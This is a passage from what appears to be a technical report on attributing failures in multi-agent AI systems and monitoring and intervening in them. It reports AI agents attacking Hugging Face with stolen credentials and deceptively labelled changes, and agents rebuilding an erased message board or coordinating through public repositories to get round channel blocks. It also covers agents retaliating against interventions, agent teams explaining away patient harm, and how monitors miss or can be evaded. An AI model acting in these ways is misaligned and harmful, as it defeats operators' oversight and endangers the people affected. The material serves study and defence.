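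The investigation of the Hugging Face incident is the most detailed public example of language models doing this work at scale. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They used roughly $400,000 in free API credits for OpenAI's models, or about $300 for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search all the transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or considering whether to alert a human. The model worked through one long stretch of text at a time, listing the relevant entries, explaining the context and rating each entry's importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent built on the same model then read the top-rated entries and a random sample, and wrote a report. The investigators checked as much of this as they could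 by hand.

The searches missed real cases and returned false ones. The one for altered tool records missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had started the main board. An earlier search for deception had missed this kind of tampering altogether. The search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten hits, of which only three to six were genuine.

One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking label, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent, running the same model, review the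 case. It suggested that the first might have overstated the concern because other agents on the board had approved the change, so the second review was a weak safeguard.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the investigators were partly relying on a model to report on copies of itself. They noticed no lies in its reports but were not confident that they would have detected them. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches. METR still thinks that people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

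### The earliest step that would have changed the outcome

Attribution means finding which agent, and which step, caused a failure of the group. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause by a counterfactual. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run τ and replace agent *i*'s action at step *t* with a correct one. Keep everything before that step, and let the later steps adapt. If the new run is τ′, then agent *i*'s mistake at step *t* is decisive when

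Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Suppose four agents handle an invoice for $500. A reads it, B looks up the supplier's bank account, C compares the payment with the original order, and D sends the money. D is not allowed to change a payment that C has approved. The bank rejects D's payment because the supplier's account accepts only dollars.

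| Step | What the agent did | Would correcting this step alone have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A reads the invoice | Recorded €500 instead of $500 | Yes, the other agents would have processed $500 |
| 2. B looks up the account | Found the right account but misspelled the street name | No, the currency would still be wrong |
| 3. C checks the order | Compared the numbers but not the currencies | Yes, C would have sent the payment back to A for correction |
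| 4. D sends the money | Sent €500, as approved | No, D could only have held the payment |

The error message comes from D, which did nothing wrong. B made a mistake that didn't matter. Steps 1 and 3 are both decisive, so the earliest-step rule selects A, which took step 1. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also distinguishes the step that introduces an error from later steps that only execute, propagate or expose it.

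The rule identifies a cause, but the best repair may be somewhere else. If the office makes C compare currencies, C will also catch the next invoice that A misreads. The rule's answer also depends on what each agent is allowed to do. If D could check the invoice and change the currency, step 4 would be decisive too.

### How well models find the step

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs that much of the later work uses. Of these, 126 come from teams assembled by a program and have at most 10 steps each. The other 58 come from one hand-built team and have up to 130 steps each. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

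GPT-4o was better at finding the agent responsible when it read the whole log at once (53.5% correct on average) than when it read one step at a time until it reported a mistake. Reading step by step worked better for finding the step where the mistake happened (14.2%). In the longest logs, the models almost never found the right step.

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) improved on these results. A model first describes how the task should go, without seeing the intermediate steps, because everything after an early mistake can look consistent with that mistake. The model then compares the run with this description and marks suspicious steps. Next, it labels how these steps are related, for example whether one builds on another or corrects it, and discards those that only inherit an error. For up to three remaining candidates, it judges whether correcting each one would have rescued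 the run. Finally, it compares the step it chose with the neighbouring steps.

| Method | Automatic teams: agent / step | Hand-built team: agent / step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% / 19.1% | 12.0% / 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 52.7% / 13.0% | 54.3% / 4.4% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 30.6% / 20.4% | 33.6% / 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, whole log | 51.1% / 38.8% | 50.0% / 18.9% |
| FALAT, best results | 68.0% / 46.0% | 73.0% / 29.1% |

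The GPT-4o figures average tests with and without the correct answer to the task. FALAT's best results for the two kinds of team come from different underlying models. On the hand-built team's runs, the step FALAT chose was within five steps of the labelled error at most 53% of the time. An operator who read only the five steps on either side of that choice would miss the labelled error in nearly half the cases. All these models are well behind the current best, so newer ones may do better.

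*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) identifies the kind of error before the agent responsible. It turns each of 14 kinds of error into a hypothesis, such as "An agent deviated from the specified task requirements". A model checks each hypothesis against the whole run and labels it supported, contradicted or unclear. It names an agent only for supported hypotheses. This approach is meant to help with errors that are visible only when several agents' logs are read together.

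They measure success with the F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false accusations and has a maximum of 100. It is not comparable with the percentages in the table. On the Aegis-Bench benchmark, the method raised one small model's score for identifying kinds of error from 15.0 to 25.1. When only the agent at fault had to be correct, that model's score rose from 27.6 to 47.9. The score for getting both the error and the agent right rose only from 5.0 to 5.9, and the best model with extra training reached 12.2. On Who&When, no version scored above 7.4 for getting both right. The method is weak at linking errors to agents, so an operator should not conclude from this evidence alone that a particular agent made a particular error.

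Attribution may be more useful over many failures than for one. In the hand-built team's runs, every method that Zhang and colleagues tried made many errors on individual runs but correctly identified the agent most often at fault. An operator with a hundred failed runs could count how many failures a method attributes to each agent and use those counts to decide which agent to examine first.

### Rerunning the failure

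Human labels are an unreliable standard. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes them as costly and often ambiguous. An expert and a model may pick different steps when a correction at either would have worked. FALAT doesn't settle such cases, because its model predicts the effect of a correction without testing it.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests proposed corrections by running them. The researchers gave 13 recent models 62 failed runs of single agents in a simulated online retailer's back office. For each run, the model chose one step and a replacement action. A program restored the exact state before that step, made the replacement and let the original agent continue, and it did this five times. Because an agent may succeed on a second try by luck, the program also reran the agent five times from the same state with the original action. The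 score is the success rate with the correction minus the rate without it. If four of five corrected runs succeed and one of five uncorrected runs does, the score is 80 − 20 = 60 points.

Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points, but none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model. The score measures whether a step is a good place to intervene, which may not be where the error began.

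In a second test, five models monitored 87 runs, including some that would succeed. They could replace one action per run, just before the agent did something irreversible, and in a typical run they had to decide whether to intervene about 17 times. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the best models at repairing failures afterwards, was the worst live supervisor. A small open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was one of the two best. Operators should therefore test models separately for repairing failures and for supervising live runs.

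Replay is harder with a real group of agents than with the simulated retailer, which behaves identically every time and which the researchers could restore completely. An operator would have to restore every agent's working text and every shared service, and cannot reverse a payment or unsend an email. Often the best available option is a rerun in a copy of the system, but it may differ from what happened.

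### Failures without a single culprit

Suppose agents B and C each calculate a total, and D adds the two. If both totals are wrong, correcting only one leaves the answer wrong, so neither step is decisive under the counterfactual definition. Now suppose B and C both check a payment that either could have stopped. Correcting either one is enough, and the earliest-step rule assigns the fault to whichever agent happened to act first.

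Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, look instead for every smallest set of corrections that restores success. In the first case, the answer is one set, {B, C}. In the second, it is two sets, {B} and {C}. Their method works in three steps:

1. Keep only the events that could have influenced the failure.
2. Correct each of these events alone and rerun the workflow.
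3. Correct the remaining pairs of events together, provided they come from different agents, neither could have influenced the other, and both feed into a later step.

The method found exactly the right sets in all 90 simulated cases within its scope and in 24 cases with a small language model. In the simulations it needed about 25 reruns per case, compared with 56 for trying every event and every pair of events. Neither rerunning with only single corrections nor having a language model read the log found any of the failures that needed two corrections. The method needs a correct version of every faulty message, and it considers at most two corrections at once. It also depends on complete records. When the researchers hid 10% of the links between events, the share of exact answers fell from 100% to 55%.

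Dividing the blame is less informative because it can give the same scores whether the operator has to fix both agents or only one. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses the Shapley value, which averages how much each correction adds across every order in which the corrections could be made. When both corrections are necessary, whichever comes second restores success, so B and C each get half the blame. When either is enough, whichever comes first restores success, and they again get half each. For joint failures, *DCFA* (2026) selects the step whose correction reduces the failure most, which gives no clear answer when several steps are equally important.

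The overloaded service is an extreme case, because silencing any one of its thousand agents removes only 5 of the 3,000 excess requests a second. Removing the whole excess this way means silencing at least 600 agents, and there are more than 10²⁹⁰ ways to choose 600. By symmetry, every agent has a Shapley share of one thousandth. No agent made a mistake, and the sensible repair is to limit the group's total request rate, which does not appear in any list of agents and steps.

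### Harmful, harmless or useful

After finding the cause, the operator still has to judge whether the pattern is useful, harmless or harmful. If the four agents that began to talk were agreeing on the order in which two teams would edit the same file, the new contact is useful, and the operator can add it to the baseline. If they exchanged a few status updates that nobody used, it is probably harmless. If they shared the answers to a test that each team was supposed to take alone, it is harmful. The graph of contacts could look the same in all three cases, so the operator has to compare what the agents did with what they were allowed to do, and ask who benefited and who was harmed.

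An agent's good motives are poor evidence that its behaviour is harmless. Agents joined the attack on Hugging Face partly to help their "peers". METR also found an exchange in which one agent vetoed another's plan to email a real person because it considered this social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the other agent dropped the plan. Someone who read only that exchange would have seen commendable restraint, but the agent that vetoed the plan was probably taking part in the attack.

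Staff can waste a correct alarm by misjudging it. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders recognised the message board, but the on-call staff still saw no need to stop the run. A more sensitive detector would not have changed that decision.

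## Intervening in a running system

Once an operator has judged a pattern harmful, they must decide how much of the system to interfere with. Blocking one payment delays one agent, while stopping the group ends every agent's work. The table lists the options from narrowest to widest.

| Intervention | What the operator must know | How fast it must act | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block or delay one action | That this action breaks a rule | Before the action takes effect | The rest of the task, or a deadline |
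| Ask a person | That the action is risky enough to justify a wait | At once to hold the action, though the answer can take longer | Work that depends on the answer |
| Correct or replace a message | What the message should say | Before the receiver reads it | Agreement between sender and receiver, who now have different versions |
| Isolate an agent | Which agent is causing the harm | Before it does more harm or recruits others | Jobs that need its answers, and files it has locked |
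| Close a channel | Every other route that could replace it | Before agents agree on a new one | Useful coordination on the same channel |
| Slow the whole group | That the group's total activity is too high | Before a shared service fails | Deadlines, including those of agents that did nothing wrong |
| Stop the whole group | That the danger outweighs all the work in progress | Before the harm becomes irreversible | Half-finished changes, and any service that people rely on |

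Narrow interventions generally need more exact knowledge than wide ones. An operator has to know what a message should have contained to correct it, but only needs to know the total load to slow a thousand agents that are overloading a service. If a danger is growing quickly and nobody understands it yet, it can therefore make sense to pause the whole group, investigate, and then release the agents that were not involved.

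Closing a channel does not reliably stop agents from communicating. OpenAI erased its agents' message board in early July 2026, but the agents had a new one within days. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes another case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 agents in separate test runs coordinated through public code repositories, which a block on internal messages alone would not have covered. Some used accounts that other agents had created.

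### Halting, suppressing and inserting

The simplest form of runtime enforcement halts the run just before an action that would break a rule. In the earlier payment example, A tries to execute payment 18 with only its own approval. A monitor that halts the run at that point leaves a trace of five events, all of which satisfy the rule.

Halting can enforce only safety properties, because only their violations happen at a definite point in the trace. It cannot enforce "agents eventually execute every approved payment", since payments still waiting when the run ends never go through. It also cannot enforce some safety properties, such as "agents execute every approved payment within 24 hours", because no monitor can stop the deadline from passing.

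A monitor that suppresses actions can drop A's request and let the run continue. B may then approve payment 18, and A can try again. A monitor that inserts actions could itself send B the request for approval. Theorists use the term "edit automaton" for a monitor that can do both.

Editing also makes some new rules enforceable. Suppose an agent must book both a flight and a hotel, or neither. A booked flight alone breaks the rule, but a later hotel booking repairs it. If a monitor that can only halt lets the flight request through, the run may end before the agent books a hotel. If it halts the run instead, the agent can't book either one. An editing monitor can hold the flight request until the hotel request arrives and then release both. In practice, however, the flight may sell out in the meantime. The agent may also wait for the flight's confirmation before it looks for a hotel, in which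 case neither booking is made.

Ferrando distinguishes rules about attempts from rules about completed effects. If the rule is "no agent ever requests an unapproved payment", A's blocked request permanently violates it, and a monitor that blocks every action while the rule is violated will refuse all later payments, including valid ones. A better gate checks whether the current request is acceptable given what has taken effect so far. Resetting the monitor after each refusal would not solve the problem, because it could erase the record of approvals and changes that later decisions depend on.

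A monitor can block an action only if the software pauses the action until the monitor approves or rejects it, as a wrapper around a tool does in Ferrando's design. Engineers also have to choose whether the software lets the action through ("fails open") or blocks it ("fails closed") when the monitor crashes or responds late. Failing closed is safer for payments, but a broken monitor can then stop the whole system.

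*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes a gate for team decisions about a shared product, such as a program. A team change takes effect only if every party votes for it, the version signed by the supervisor exactly matches the proposed version, and the result satisfies a safety condition. The exact match prevents agents from getting approval for one version and releasing another. An agent with permission to act alone can change its own part, but only if the combined product stays safe. The paper proves that a product that starts safe remains safe under these rules, whatever the agents propose. The proof covers only the gate in the model, so it doesn't show that agents in a deployed system can't bypass it.

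### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, turn enforcement into a small rule language for language-model agents. A rule has three parts: an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, and the recipient is not a family member, ask the user. There are four kinds of response:

- Stop the task.
- Ask the user whether to proceed.
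- Carry out a prepared action, such as increasing a car's following distance.
- Tell the model which rule it has broken and have it plan a different action.

The researchers tested AgentSpec on 30 risky programming requests in each of 25 categories. The agent wrote and tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the code did not contain the requested fault, which fits the paper's headline figure of over 90%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one intervention in six was unnecessary. Detection was also uneven, and the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs with one kind of security weakness.

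The rules prevented a simulated household robot from doing any of the hazardous tasks in ten categories, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, a simulated car with AgentSpec obeyed the traffic rules in every run. The checks add only milliseconds of delay. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so these are good results for dangers they already knew about.

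Rules written by OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, did less well. They caught 87% of risky code and about 71% of the robot's hazards, and kept the car within the law in five of the eight scenarios. AgentSpec's tests also involve only one agent at a time. To enforce the payment rule, a condition would have to check a shared record of what other agents had approved, as well as the agent's own history.

### Shields for groups of learning agents

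In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, and some of the actions it tries may be dangerous. A shield replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, both during training and afterwards. With several agents, the shield has to examine their joint action, which is the combination of all their next actions. For example, two robots may be about to drive onto the same square. Each move would be harmless alone, but together they would cause a collision, so the shield lets one robot go and makes the other wait.

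Engineers compute a shield in advance from a model of the environment. A central shield has to cover every combination of the agents' states and actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. This is the state explosion problem. For two robots that can wait or move in four directions on a 10 × 10 grid, there are about 100² = 10,000 joint positions and 5² = 25 joint actions, or 250,000 combinations. For four robots, there are 100⁴ × 5⁴, or about 62 billion. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) reports that a central shield could not be built for more than two agents on its maps.

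They therefore split each map into blocks of 3 × 3 squares and gave each block its own "factored" shield. This prevented all collisions in the tests with two agents, and they could also use it with four. However, *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that neighbouring shields do not share information, so they can reject safe moves and leave robots stuck at the border between blocks.

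*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes other work that merges the shields of nearby agents as they move. Its own approach draws on assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component guarantees certain behaviour, provided the others meet their own guarantees. In a line of cars, for example, each car's shield could keep a safe distance on the assumption that the car in front never brakes harder than an agreed limit, and hold its own car to the same limit. The engineer then needs one small shield per car instead of one for the whole line.

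The same idea would protect the overloaded service. If each of the 1,000 agents may send at most 2 requests a second, the total can never exceed 2,000 a second, and no central monitor has to count requests. But an agent that is busy while the other 999 are idle still gets only 2 requests a second, even though the service is nearly idle. Shields also need a model of how actions change the environment, which engineers can write for robots on a grid but rarely for agents that exchange free text.

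### Predicting a violation with ProbGuard

A gate that waits for the forbidden action can be too late. By the time a car is about to hit another, braking may not help. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that estimates the risk ahead and intervenes when it gets too high. It works in four steps:

1. Experts choose a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination is an abstract state.
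2. The engineers record runs and count how often each abstract state follows each other one. From these counts, they build a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state.
3. A model checker calculates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from each abstract state.
4. During a run, the monitor finds the current abstract state and intervenes if its risk is above a limit.

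Suppose the states are "normal", "risky", "unsafe" and "finished". From "risky", the chance of "unsafe" next is 0.3, of "normal" 0.5 and of "finished" 0.2. From "normal", the chance of "risky" is 0.1, and otherwise the agent finishes. Let *r* be the risk of ever becoming unsafe from "risky", and *n* the risk from "normal". Then

*r* = 0.3 + 0.5*n* and *n* = 0.1*r*.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *r* = 0.3 + 0.05*r*, so *r* = 0.3/0.95 ≈ 0.316 and *n* ≈ 0.032. The risk from "risky" is slightly above 0.3 because the agent can return to "normal" and become risky again. With a limit of 0.2, the monitor intervenes only in "risky". ProbGuard states the limit as a minimum chance of staying safe, so a risk limit of 0.2 is a threshold of 0.8.

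The right limit depends on how much is lost by stopping. If a stop causes a loss *C* and always prevents a harm that would cause a loss *H*, then stopping is better when the risk is greater than *C*/*H*. A limit of 0.2 is right if the loss from the harm is five times the loss from a stop. Stopping would be better even in "normal" if the loss from the harm were more than about 32 times as large.

The table shows results for simulated household agents running on GPT-4o-mini. "Warn" means the monitor alerted the agent to the risk and let it plan again.

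| Response | Risk limit | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.1 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.1 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Under the strictest limit, stopping the agent made it nearly useless, since at least 87% of runs were neither unsafe nor complete. In every 100 runs, stopping prevented about 38 unsafe runs but reduced completed tasks by 49, while warning the agent prevented about 27 unsafe runs and reduced completed tasks by only 12. Warning therefore seems better for a moderate risk, provided the agent is willing and able to correct itself. If the harm is irreversible, the 14% of runs that were still unsafe with warnings may be too many.

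The driving tests show the same trade-off. With a risk limit of 0.7, ProbGuard raised no false alarms in safe runs and warned of every violation, between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. The shortest warning is useless because the monitor needs about 0.1 seconds to calculate the risk. A limit of 0.3 gave warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but the false-alarm rate was 100%.

The estimates also rest on little data, since the researchers learned each chain from 30 runs. To be 95% confident that the estimated risk was accurate to within 0.1, they would have needed at least 185 runs for the cars and at least 530 for the household agents. An error of 0.1 would not change the decisions in the example with four states, but it could easily change them where the risk is close to the limit. More data would not help if the abstract states leave out something important, such as how many times the agent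 has already failed.

ProbGuard's tests each monitored one car or one household agent. To monitor a group, engineers could choose facts about the whole group, such as "the load is above 1,800 requests a second". Recording three true-or-false facts about each of ten agents would instead produce 2³⁰, or about a billion, abstract states, and recorded runs would never visit most of them.

### Sanctions and limits on communication

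An operator can change the conditions in which agents work instead of intervening in single actions. One way is to leave agents free to break norms but penalise violations. A penalty deters an agent that weighs gains against losses if the penalty times the chance of being caught exceeds the gain. If an agent gains 10 job slots by jumping a queue and the monitor catches one attempt in five, the penalty must exceed 50 slots.

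Sanctions work best in small groups whose members meet repeatedly and know one another's identities. Many AI agents fail these conditions. An agent whose run ends in an hour loses nothing if the operator bans it tomorrow, and an agent that can create new accounts can escape a bad record. The operator may also punish the wrong agent, because current attribution methods often misidentify the one responsible. Charging the agent's owner is probably more effective, because the owner will still be there after the run ends and can choose a different model or rewrite the agent's instructions.

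Limiting communication between agents can hurt as much as it helps. When Paliskara and colleagues removed the channel between agents that shared a computing budget, the value of their finished jobs fell from 30% of the best possible to 7% with Claude Opus 5, and from 12% to 2% with Sonnet 5. Without a channel, teams that arranged group meals and trips also rarely honoured the special request. Agents in a clinic were an exception, probably because they still shared patient notes.

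### A designated leader

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines why teams of AI agents behave less ethically than single agents and what restores good conduct. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of at least (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between patient safety and the cost target.

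A team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents caught fewer cases than a single agent running the same model. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole program was safe, and when they noticed harm outside their own part, they were more likely to ignore it or explain it away.

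The only remedy that worked with every model was to have the manager write a document stating the safety requirements and to make one programmer safety lead, with permission to change any file. This combination remained effective even in the worst tenth of runs. The safety lead alone was the next best remedy but worked unevenly, and the document alone helped only modestly. A group chat helped only partly, and only with some models. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system.

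The researchers set up these roles before the work began, so the experiment doesn't show whether an operator could rescue a team by appointing a lead halfway through.

### Remedies that did not carry over

Paliskara and colleagues also tested a team leader, an extra agent with no user of its own. The results show that how well a remedy works depends heavily on the cause of the failure. In the computing budget environment, every version of the leader improved the team's results, even one that could only give advice. With a leader told to put the most valuable jobs first, teams of four and eight outperformed the single coordinating agent, but teams of sixteen did not.

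The table shows remedies in two other environments. For group orders, the researchers reran only cases the team had previously failed, so the "before" column there shows the success rate of a rerun without the remedy. Figures are listed for Opus 5 first, then Sonnet 5.

| Environment | Remedy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Instructions to book urgent patients the same day, use what other callers report, and book before ending the call | 70.5% / 65.3% | 95.3% / 91.8% |
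| Group orders | Only a leader may place the order | 45.5% / 30.3% | 47.4% / 29.4% |
| Group orders | No order until the agent placing it has read its messages | 45.5% / 30.3% | 73.1% / 62.3% |

The leader did not improve group orders, probably because these teams did not lack leadership. Their problem was unread messages, which a leader can have too. The second remedy addresses this cause directly with an ordinary enforcement rule, which software can apply without understanding the messages. The rule could delay an order forever if messages keep arriving, so a designer might count only those that arrived before the agent tried to order.

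The best remedy for the queue of program changes combined a leader, a known order of priority and an early decision to drop the last change. It brought teams with both models to 97% of the best possible value, although the researchers ran it only five times per scenario. Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priority did about as well without a leader. An operator should therefore find out what a team lacks before adding a leader.

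### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have decades of experience stopping a large group of independent agents, many of them now computer programs. American exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, they close for the day. Regulators introduced the first version of these halts after the crash of October 1987. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

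A trading halt requires very little information, since nobody has to know who is selling or why. The limit that triggers it is public and applies to everyone. A short pause can be enough when the traders are machines. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in a leading futures contract for five seconds, and the contract's price began to recover soon afterwards.

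China's experience was much worse. On 4 January 2016, it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closure for the day after 7%. The market hit both limits that day and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended the rule. Many observers blamed the small gap between the limits, because after the first halt traders hurried to sell before the second. Traders can plan around a public limit, and AI agents that can read the rule could do the same.

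Trading halts are also a limited precedent for pausing AI agents. Share prices give exchanges a single number to watch and an obvious way to restart, but a group of AI agents may have neither. A pause helps traders partly because they can use it to look for news, while paused agents will resume exactly where they left off unless somebody changes their instructions, information or access.

### When the intervention causes the damage

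A false stop in a group disrupts more than the blocked action, because other agents may be waiting for that action's result. In the clinic, the software that ran the agents "retired" any agent that gave five empty replies in a row, which is a reasonable way to deal with a stuck program. GPT-5.6 Terra's agents, working without a channel between them, triggered this rule in 118 of 120 runs, and 75 later calls to retired agents went unanswered. These included calls from at least 63 urgent patients, none of whom got an appointment in time. The operator should therefore reassign an agent's jobs, release its locks and redirect its messages before isolating it.

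An agent that loses access without explanation might also mistake the intervention for deliberate obstruction and retaliate, as agents did in Anthropic's conflict experiment, or it might look for a way around the restriction. A short notice saying who stopped the action and why should reduce this risk, but it also shows a misbehaving agent what the monitor can detect.

Predictions also become less reliable when agents adapt. ProbGuard learns how agents behave without interventions. Once its warnings change what the agents do, its probabilities no longer match their behaviour, and engineers need new recordings made with the monitor switched on. In reinforcement learning, an agent that has always trained with a shield may never learn to avoid the actions the shield replaces, so switching the shield off can be more dangerous than never having had one.

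Restarting paused agents is risky too. Suppose the thousand agents normally send 1,500 requests a second to a service that can handle 2,000. After a pause of 60 seconds, 90,000 requests are waiting. If every agent resumes at its full rate of 5 requests a second, the service receives 5,000 a second and fails again. If the operator instead releases the backlog at 500 requests a second, which is the service's spare capacity, the backlog clears in three minutes.

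## Testing whether the monitoring works

Blocking, isolating or pausing agents helps only if an alarm comes in time and somebody acts on it. Before operators rely on a monitoring system, they should test the whole chain, from the agent's action to the human response.

### Four measures

Four measures describe how well a monitoring system works:

- Coverage is the share of relevant actions that the monitor sees.
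- The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that it flags, among those it sees.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.
- Delay is the time from the first sign of trouble to a response.

The share of harmful actions a monitor catches is its coverage multiplied by its detection rate. A monitor that covers 60% of actions and flags 90% of the harmful ones among them would catch 54% of all harmful actions. The true figure may be lower, because an agent looking for a way round a restriction is more likely than others to use a path the monitor doesn't cover.

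A false alarm rate is hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it is measured per event or per task. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of individual events will, if the errors are independent, raise at least one false alarm in 40% of harmless tasks with ten events and 64% of those with twenty.

The rates also depend on where the operator sets the alarm threshold, which the AUC does not reflect. Gao tested a probe that had an AUC of 0.92 at spotting agents about to follow a planted instruction. At the threshold chosen for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 harmful cases. The sample is small, but the AUC alone would have suggested a useful monitor. Two other monitors, with thresholds chosen for 10% false alarms, had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new data.

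*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) assesses delay using a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the harmful goal. In one example, an agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A first flag at message 1 is too early to be justified, and one at message 71 is too late to help. The median window was ten messages when a user had split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and only two when the instruction was hidden in a tool's output. On the split requests, the monitors that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.95, but every monitor was poor at placing its first flag inside the window.

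### Ten harmful interactions in a million

Suppose that a group of agents has a million interactions a day, and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor sees them all, catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it raises

10 × 0.9 = 9 true alarms and 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

Only 9 of 1,009 daily alarms (0.9%) are true. Reviewing all of them at five minutes each takes 84 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than ten people.

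A better detection rate would hardly help, because even perfect detection would add only one true alarm a day and leave the share of true alarms at about 1%. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise that share to about 8% and cut the work to nine hours.

Benchmarks tend to hide this problem because they contain so many harmful cases. If half the cases were harmful, 99.9% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues report how many harmful cases a monitor catches at a fixed false alarm rate, rather than F1 scores.

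A rate of 0.1% is also optimistic. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested whether three recent models could identify the agent decisions that a user should be told about. Their false alarm rates ranged from 12% to 88%, depending on the model, the benchmark and the information the model received. Everyday interactions may be easier to judge than these test cases. But even at 12%, a million harmless interactions a day would produce 120,000 false alarms, which would take 10,000 hours to review.

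### What a second check changes

An operator could add a second monitor with the same error rates and call a person only when both raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, the second monitor repeats only one of the first monitor's 1,000 false alarms. It also repeats only 90% of the true alarms, so the pair catches 8.1 harmful interactions a day instead of 9.

Monitors built on similar models are unlikely to be independent. If each has a false alarm rate *f*, and φ is the correlation between their false alarms, the probability that both wrongly flag the same harmless interaction is

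*f*² + φ*f*(1 − *f*).

When *f* is small, this is roughly φ*f*, so the second monitor repeats a fraction of about φ of the first monitor's false alarms. The table uses φ = 0.39 for both false alarms and misses.

| Call a person if | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share true | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The single monitor flags | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 |
| Both flag, independent errors | 8.1 | 1 | 89% | 0.8 |
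| Both flag, correlated errors | 8.5 | 392 | 2.1% | 33 |
| Either flags, independent errors | 9.9 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 167 |

The value 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. It is the average correlation, φ, between the models' errors. *k* judges are worth *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent votes, so these nine were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. These were language tasks with error rates of around 30%, so the correlation between real monitors could be quite different.

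Using better models as monitors may not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. Using a different kind of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built specifically for judging made mistakes in the same places. A second check is probably more independent if it uses different evidence. For example, if the first monitor reads an agent's transcript, the second could compare the shared service's log with the agent's permissions.

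### guardscope: which actions a control checks

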